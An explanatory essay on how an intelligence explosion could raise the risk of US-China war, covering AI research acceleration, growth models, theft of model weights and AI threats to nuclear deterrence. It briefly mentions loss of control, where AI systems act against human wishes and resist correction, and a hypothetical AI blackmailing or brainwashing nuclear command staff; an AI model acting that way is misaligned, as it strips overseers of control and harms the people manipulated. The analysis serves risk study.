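# The risk of war or catastrophe during an intelligence explosion, and why the outcome is uncertain

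## What an intelligence explosion is and how it could lead to war

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that begins when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

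That proviso concerned the machine, but analysts of international politics also worry about how states might act. A country that expects a rival to reach an intelligence explosion first may try to stop the rival, or may rush and take risks it would otherwise refuse.

Good's ultraintelligent machine corresponds to what writers now call superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. The risk of war depends heavily on the time between AGI and superintelligence. Governments and armies could adapt gradually if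 it lasted decades, but an intelligence explosion could shorten it to years or months.

### The feedback loop

A developer trains a more capable model and sets many copies of it to work as researchers, writing code, planning experiments and reading the results. The developer now has far more research labour than it could ever hire. But most ideas need testing on large numbers of expensive chips, so the gain depends on how far extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Whatever gain results leads to better training methods, which the developer uses to train an even more capable model, and the process repeats.

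Progress accelerates only if each improvement arrives sooner after the last. AI could take over all the research and still improve at a steady or falling rate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon fully automating AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion following, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress. The feedback loop can also include hardware. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could help design chips and expand their production, and that better AI attracts more investment, which pays for more chips.

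### The pace in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, usually in software engineering, and records how long they need. It then tests how often a model succeeds at the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the model can do, and the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would.

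Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In March 2025 the best models managed tasks of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

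The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

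Models also do best on tasks with checkable answers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the feedback loop because choosing what to research next also takes judgement.

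METR made a more direct measurement at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which gave it access to internal data on its research and let it interview staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck ahead that would stop it. Outsiders cannot follow the whole argument, however, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and also states that much of this evidence had several plausible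 readings. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still make a case for one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, because the acceleration shows up only when the unreleased models are included.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's estimate and moved its own dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), written about eighteen months earlier. The forecasters were very surprised, because less than three months before the update, their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%.

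All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's estimate influenced them more than any other single source, so their forecast does not independently confirm it.

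Other evidence points to a slower pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

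These findings can all be true, because a model may complete a well-specified task that would take a person three working days and still do badly on a loosely specified one that would take an afternoon. It would help to know how much of AI research is well specified, but Anthropic has redacted some of the best evidence on that.

### The rivals, and some terms from the study of war

The United States and China matter most here. Both have nuclear weapons, and what happens to Taiwan matters to both, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. The leading American AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Companies hold the leading AI systems, whereas governments owned the bombs in the nuclear arms race.

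Talk of an AI race is common in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Such a rivalry can become what scholars of international relations call a **security dilemma**, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. They respond in kind, and everyone may end up in greater danger although nobody wanted a fight. AI rivalries are prone to this because the same model can help to defend a computer network or to break into one, and because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way intelligence services count planes and missiles.

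**Second-strike capability** is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. States maintain it by keeping some of their weapons hidden or mobile, especially on submarines. When both sides have it, neither can expect to survive striking first, so most strategists regard it as the foundation of nuclear deterrence.

A **preventive attack** aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A standard example is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. A **pre-emptive attack** responds to an attack that the state believes is about to happen. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's air force in June 1967, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. States normally have years to decide on a preventive attack, but only days or hours to decide on a pre-emptive one. An intelligence explosion could leave so little time for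 the preventive decision that the two would feel much alike.

### The bad branch and the good one

The fear rests on a series of linked claims. One side's lead in AI would grow quickly, and its rivals would see this and believe the lead will be decisive. They would then attack, which could escalate, or cut corners to catch up, which could lead to AI that escapes control.

The path to war could start with a developer or state that is a few months ahead when the feedback loop takes hold. If progress then accelerates and the laggard cannot copy the leader, the same few months will mean a much larger difference in what the two sides' systems can do. But the laggard may be able to copy the leader. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

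A preventive war also requires rivals to notice the lead. Companies keep their strongest models in-house for a time, so a foreign government may notice a lead late or perceive one that doesn't exist. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which makes a preventive war less likely but carelessness about the technology more likely.

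A rival that does take it seriously has to judge whether the lead will amount to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. In the most alarming version, AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile, eliminating the opponent's second-strike capability. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures. But a government that expects to lose its deterrent has the same motive to act whether or not it is right.

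The government that is behind may launch cyberattacks on the leading state's AI programme, strike its data centres, or use military force in a crisis over Taiwan. It may also, or instead, develop its own AI faster, with less testing and weaker safeguards, and the leading state may do the same to stay ahead.

The danger on the first fork is escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over its ostensibly harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a visible intelligence explosion would make such a gamble more likely. The second fork leads to loss of control, which can happen without a war and means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.

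This sequence leads to war only if all five claims hold. If each had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the probability of all five holding would be 1 in 32. That figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out paths to war that skip some of these steps. For example, a false alarm can start a war even if no one has a real lead.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could lead to a general war, distinguishes two ways peace might fail. First, there may be no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in keeping, for instance because the leader in AI will soon outmatch the rest of the world and cannot credibly promise restraint. Second, such an arrangement may exist, but decision-makers may fail to reach it because they misread their position or cannot build trust in an unprecedented arrangement quickly enough. Better analysis and early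 diplomacy could help with the second problem, while the first calls for a new way to make promises credible.

The same technology could also reduce the risk of war. Rapid growth could make scarcity a weaker motive for conflict. AI that forecasts well and is less prone to human bias and emotion could help governments avoid some of the misjudgements that lead to war. It could also help monitor arms-control agreements. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes AI inspectors that would verify compliance with a treaty without revealing other secrets, and AI arbiters that both sides trust to enforce a bargain, which would make it easier for rivals to rely on each other's promises. These tools have to work well, and rivals have to trust them, before the dangerous period is over. According to the essay, the risks will probably rise before the tools are ready, but developing the tools faster could shorten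 the delay.

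## How a small lead could grow, and what limits it

Suppose one developer automates its AI research six months before its rival, and its progress then runs ten times faster. When the rival reaches the same point, it is still only six months behind on the calendar, but the leader's systems are ahead by the equivalent of five years of progress at the old pace.

The gap then depends on how the pace changes. If the rival also speeds up tenfold and both sides hold that speed, the rival reaches each level of capability six months after the leader did, and the gap stays at sixty months of progress at the old pace. If the pace keeps rising, each half-year brings more progress than the one before, so a six-month lead becomes a larger and larger gap in capability. If capability has a ceiling, the gap shrinks once the leader reaches it, because the leader can go no further while the rival catches up.

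The table below shows the gap between the leader and its rival, measured in months of progress at the pace before automation. In the last two columns, each side moves at ten times that pace for the first six months after it automates, then at twenty times, then at forty. The rival follows the same schedule six months later. The ceiling is 180 months of progress.

| Months since the leader automated | Both hold a tenfold pace | Pace doubles every six months | Pace doubles, then meets the ceiling |
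|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| 18 | 60 | 240 | 0 |
| 24 | 60 | 480 | 0 |

The leader is never more than six months ahead on the calendar in any column. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the size of this lead, because it looks modest in calendar time but may look enormous when they compare the two sides' systems.

The example favors the leader because it assumes the full tenfold speed from the first day. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that the pace would take about a year and a half to rise tenfold after full automation, provided that recent returns to research held up and no other bottleneck appeared. If the pace rose by the same percentage every month until it reached that level, the leader would be ahead by only about nine months of progress at the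 old pace when the rival automated, and by about forty-two months a year later. The rival would therefore have more time to notice and respond than the example suggests.

### When progress speeds itself up

Whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising depends on whether the extra research done by better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries, since the easy ones are made first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with a standard equation in which capability, A, improves at the rate kAʳ, where k is a constant. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, so capability rises by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, the percentage falls over time. If r is above 1, the percentage rises, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and takes the infinity as a sign that the equation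 will stop fitting before then.

Economists calculate r from two effects that slow research. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output, and λ measures how much the extra labour counts. Ideas also get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and β measures how quickly. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency gives its developer twice as many researchers, and r equals 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates only when λ is larger than β.

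Tom Davidson and his colleagues at the research group Forethought express the condition as each doubling of capability yielding more than one further doubling for the same effort. Leaving duplication aside, a doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. The next doubling then comes sooner than the last if it needs less than twice as much work, and later if it needs more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar threshold and shows that below it, AI keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year.

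Chan and colleagues report estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill define r slightly differently, as the returns to research effort, but growth again accelerates when r exceeds 1. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above that threshold. However, the data are limited, and the estimates concern what would happen after full automation.

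Today's feedback loop looks weaker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that progress would accelerate without more people or chips only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. It has been increasing lately, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

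Even above the threshold, each pass through the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI would take over making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord proves that growth of this kind is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. Training a new model or building a new chip takes some minimum time.

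He finds it plausible that an explosion would instead go through three phases. Growth would speed up while automation shortened the loop, settle at a very fast but steady percentage rate once the loop could not get any shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. A leader and a rival on that path would move through the table's columns in turn, with the gap between them widening in the first phase, holding steady in the second and closing in the third.

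The gap might not close completely. Some of the ceilings Ord lists depend on resources, such as how much intelligence a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. If those ceilings are what limit growth, the side with more chips will level off higher and stay ahead. A government also couldn't tell from early growth figures which phase would come next, because, as Ord shows, returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

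The speed also depends on what AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. A developer can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI redesigning the program that surrounds it, to decades, for a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A software explosion could therefore open a gap fastest, and could happen inside a single company. An explosion driven by chip production would need factories, energy and suppliers, and rivals could see the construction.

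A lead can matter even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would still bring as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

### What could hold the leader back

The philosopher David Thorstad is among the best-known sceptics of an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among those who think arguments for an explosion rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can delay a whole process, and that enormous gains in computing power have produced much smaller gains in what computers can do.

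The first objection has a fairly good answer, because estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder to find. Those estimates could still be wrong, or stop holding once the easy efficiency gains are gone. The objection about small gains depends on how gains are measured. Progress in chess programs can look small on the Elo scale, which ranks players, because their ratings have risen roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially. But Ord notes that Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have also grown exponentially. Since there is no agreed scale for intelligence, this reply weakens confident claims on both sides.

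The objection about slow steps is harder to answer, and computing power is the main example. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI can do expert-level research at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. But those AI researchers would need the same chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

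Whether this rules out a software explosion depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which nobody outside the companies knows. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot set off an explosion, but it still might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. People can already extrapolate from very small models for some purposes, and AI might get better at it, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

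Training is also slow. A large run can take three months or more, so a leader with a six-month head start has time for about two of them before its rival automates. Two new models seem unlikely to provide five years of progress unless each is an extraordinary jump or most of the gains come from other sources. Those gains might come from further training of finished models or from more efficient methods that shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

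A shortage of data may limit military uses of AI more than it limits AI research. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. But models now learn mathematics and programming largely by attempting problems and checking the results, and much of AI research suits that method. Biology relies more on slow and costly feedback from the physical world, and the same is presumably true of most weapons development. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that only "narrow" capabilities will accelerate, with AI becoming very good at optimising AI but improving much more slowly at everything else. A foreign government might then see measures of AI research progress rise explosively, with little effect on its security.

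Most of these limits slow both sides. If they cut the leader's speed-up from ten times to three, then by the time a rival automates six months later, the leader will have made eighteen months of progress at the old pace. A shortage of computing power, however, hurts the side with fewer chips more.

### Theft, copying and the gap with China

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones. That is close enough to the six-month gap in the example to make the example relevant, but three-month and nine-month gaps would lead to very different results, and public comparisons cannot show which is closer to the actual gap. Companies also keep their strongest models in-house for a time, so comparing public models will understate the American lead if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do.

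Measuring a lead as a single number of months also mixes up how good a country's models are with how much the country gets out of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American restrictions on chip exports. Many people concluded that China would always catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on research at the American think tank RAND, replies that matching a rival's models is different from matching its economic results. A country with an equally good model but far fewer chips can run fewer copies of it, and so gets less research and production from it.

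Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that there may never be a large lead if progress is fairly slow, or if the laggard can still steal model weights deep into an intelligence explosion. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. But China has less computing power than the United States, which might stop it from competing even with the same models.

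In the earlier example, suppose the rival steals a month-old model six months after the leader automated. The gap would fall from sixty months of progress at the old pace to ten. The rival would also have an automated researcher, so it could speed up immediately, as far as its chips allowed. Stealing a description of the leader's methods would help less, because the rival would still have to train its own model.

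In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, participants disagreed about how well this would work at very high speeds. One argued that a leader would need a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Another replied that people leak, spy and copy at an ordinary human pace. If the leader were progressing a hundred times faster than before, then in the month a secret took to reach the rival, the leader would make more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

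That argument is good for ideas that pass from person to person, but weaker for stolen weights, which a spy can copy all at once, and weaker still if the rival's own AI does the spying. Much therefore depends on whether the leading companies can protect their models. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Those analysts may be right, but a leader that expected this would have a strong reason to tighten its security before the intelligence explosion began.

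### From better AI to military power

Unless its advantage lies in software, a country with a research lead must design a weapon, test it, manufacture it, deliver it to units and train them to use it before the lead helps it fight. Past programmes give some idea of how long this takes. The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in 1945, under wartime pressure and at vast expense. The United States awarded the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

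AI would probably shorten weapon design more than any other stage. Much of the work is calculation and simulation, and a large AI workforce might do in weeks what takes engineers years. Testing is harder to speed up, because missiles have to be flown and materials take time to age. Better simulation would reduce the number of tests, but few commanders would rely in a war on a weapon that had only been tested in simulation. Even a fast programme might need months of testing.

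**Manufacture** could take longer still. A state may need new factories, specialised materials and machines that only a few firms make, which normally take years to obtain, though converting existing factories could save much of that time. **Deployment and training** usually add months or more, because units have to learn to use the weapon and commanders have to learn to plan around it. Autonomous weapons would shorten this step, because a state can copy a trained AI pilot into every aircraft of the same type.

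As AI speeds up some steps in developing a weapon, the steps it doesn't speed up soon take most of the time. If a programme lasts ten years and four of them are spent on design, reducing the design time to nothing and changing nothing else would still leave six years of work. The whole programme would speed up by a factor of only 1.7.

Citing James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, Rendall and colleagues note that even the most brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, also accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But Rendall and colleagues also describe a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years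 of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The disagreement is largely about whether AI would speed up the physical steps too, for example by running robots that build more robots and factories. If it did, the six years in the example could shrink a great deal; otherwise, the leader would wait years for weapons built from its excellent designs.

Delay can weaken the leader's advantage even when it affects both sides equally. If both sides need six years to turn a design into a weapon, the leader still gets its weapon first, but the rival has six years to steal the design, attack or prepare a defence. Delay also gives the leader time to replace the design with a better one, although it then has to start manufacturing again.

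Cyberattack is the main exception, because a state can develop and use a tool for breaking into computers without building anything physical, and both attackers and defenders can work at the speed of AI. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. But they expect defences to keep pace more easily with digital threats than with, say, a new biological virus, which spreads by itself while vaccines have to be manufactured and given to people one at a time.

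### When a gap becomes decisive

Delaney argues that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, so the United States would not gain it by reaching superintelligence a week before China. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good, China is unlikely to lose its independence. The danger comes when the leader can use a large gap to interfere with its rival's AI development and gain an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage. The lead has to last through all of these steps, each of which takes time.

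The economic step alone could be enough. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, the leading country pulls further ahead, for the same reason that the gap widened in the table. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, the leader is twice as large when output doubles every year and ten times as large when output grows tenfold every year.

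Forethought concludes that, in the extreme case, the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so. A country that kept trading freely and selling its technology abroad would speed up other countries' growth too. The analysis does not cover whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, which is a large omission if a rival has nuclear weapons.

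*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the RAND report behind the essay on DeepSeek, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in technology, adoption and hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the follower often catches up because technology spreads and investment takes time to adjust. The other recurring outcome is that feedback is strong enough for even a modest lead to grow into extreme dominance.

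An intelligence explosion would be enough to make a lead grow, but a lead can also grow without AI improving itself. A leader that uses its AI more widely collects more experience to train on, and one that earns more from its AI can buy more hardware. This weakens a common reason for complacency, the belief that a lead will fade if there is no explosion. The follower does have better prospects without an explosion, because its countermeasures can delay or prevent a lead built on use and investment but generally do little against an explosion that is already under way. In both cases, countermeasures work much better while the gap is small.

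The simulations show possible outcomes but don't estimate how likely they are. They assume AGI can fully replace human labour and that people can deploy it reliably, and they leave out misuse and loss of control. A leader that had to stop and fix dangerous systems would lose some of its advantage.

A state also has to make good use of its AI. The United States could have the best models and still lose ground if its industry and armed forces were slow to adopt them. China could gain with slightly weaker models by using them in more factories, though it would need enough chips to run them. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers a framework for explaining how either country might gain or lose geopolitical power as AGI develops.

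Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let its holder achieve its aims with negligible losses. A country with a merely decisive advantage could be almost certain to win a confrontation and still decide against one, because it would lose trade and tie up resources. If some of the loser's nuclear weapons survived, the victor could also lose several of its cities.

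## Whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The value of a lead in AI over a nuclear-armed rival depends on how many of the rival's weapons could survive an attack and reach their targets.

### Why mutual vulnerability restrains states

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nuclear weapons removed that step, so a country that is losing a war can still devastate the winner. James Fearon builds on this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the United States' and 2% the size of China's. In the past, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great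 power. Now its own weapons make an invasion too dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

Nuclear states can still fight each other. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A country with superb drones and an enormous economy might therefore take marginal territory from a nuclear rival, but it could not safely march on the capital. It also could not easily get its way with nuclear threats. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that carrying out such a threat would invite retaliation, so the target has good reason to doubt it.

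In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace consider three ways a state might escape this vulnerability. It could destroy all its rival's weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", shoot down whatever the rival launches in return, or disable the command systems that would order retaliation.

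### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI might help by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor and recognising patterns that people would miss. Winter-Levy thinks this is much harder than it sounds, partly because the hunter would have to put some sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them. British and Chinese submarines should be easier to follow because they have to pass through known chokepoints. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that tracking even these would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

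Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is less reassured. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that submarines have been safe more because finding and tracking them is expensive than because physics makes it difficult. If AI made hardware cheap, a country could afford enough satellites to search the oceans and enough underwater drones to follow any submarines they found.

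Submarines have partly lost their concealment before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force, and no war followed.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, and AI may threaten these sooner. Intelligence agencies already collect more images and signals than their analysts can review, and AI is good at sorting this kind of data. But Horowitz points out that a launcher can drive away after an attacker finds it and before a weapon arrives. The defender can also build decoys or hang netting over roads, which doesn't require advanced AI.

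### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37% (0.99^100). To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number surviving |
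|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 0.01 |

If a defender had 300 launchers and an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker would have only a 5% chance of destroying them all. Submarines make the attacker's task harder, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

All this assumes that the launchers survive or fail independently. Suppose instead that the attacker has a single method with a 90% chance of defeating every launcher at once, perhaps by exploiting a flaw they all share. If the attacker instead had an independent 90% chance against each launcher, the chance of defeating them all would be only about 1 in 38,000. A very capable AI might be good at finding such a shared flaw, so the table is less reassuring than it seems.

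But if a shared method failed, all 100 launchers would survive, whereas an attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each launcher would usually face only one or two survivors. States also keep different kinds of weapon so that no single flaw exposes them all. If submarines, trucks and silos each required a separate method with a 90% chance of working, the chance that all three worked would be 73%.

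How good the odds must be depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I a fixed cost of acting. The strike pays only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If we ignore the fixed cost, an attacker with a 37% chance of success must value victory at 1.7 times the damage it would suffer from retaliation for an attack to be worthwhile. With a 90% chance, victory need only be worth a ninth of that damage. A leader who decided purely by this calculation would become harder to deter well before success was certain.

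In the formula, retaliation is all or nothing, but strategists disagree about whether a partly successful first strike would matter. According to Winter-Levy, many academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly pointless because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could change a government's calculations long before it made a perfect strike possible.

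### Missile defence

An attacker with a defence that stops most missiles could succeed with a less thorough first strike. In the example, suppose each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops each missile with probability 0.9. An attacker with a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher would then have a 90% chance of escaping all retaliation, the same as with a 0.999 chance and no defence.

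Stopping a full-scale attack without striking first is much harder. The defender has less than thirty minutes to track hundreds of missiles, pick out the warheads from among the decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy mentions plans for an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and still be able to stop only an attack from an arsenal the size of North Korea's.

Cost is part of the problem. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can just build more missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this by the mid-2030s. If the leading country's interceptors fell to $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender could afford to keep building interceptors.

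Pimpale's evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21–22%. Even if AI made all of that work free, their costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in production. He expects some, because much of a component's price covers engineering and testing, but this is the less certain part of his forecast.

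Fearon responds that a state facing a nearly perfect missile defence would find other means of delivery. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might hide weapons near or inside its enemy's territory in advance, which the leader's AI would also have to detect.

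### Disabling command systems

A state could also try to block its rival's launch orders rather than destroy its weapons. Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to help do this, and also the hardest to assess, because governments keep the details of the networks that carry these orders secret.

But this method would be hard to rely on by itself. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground. Some have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are killed. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for a similar purpose. Fearon adds that a cyberattack would disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons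 or overthrow the government before communications recovered. If the victim discovered the intrusion early, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

### Fearon's case that the obstacles will remain

Fearon also objects to how people argue about advanced AI. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. If someone suggests that AI could break into a nuclear command network, he replies that the state could disconnect the network from the outside world. The other person can then suggest that AI might blackmail or brainwash the people who run it. Fearon has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in a world where AI could do so.

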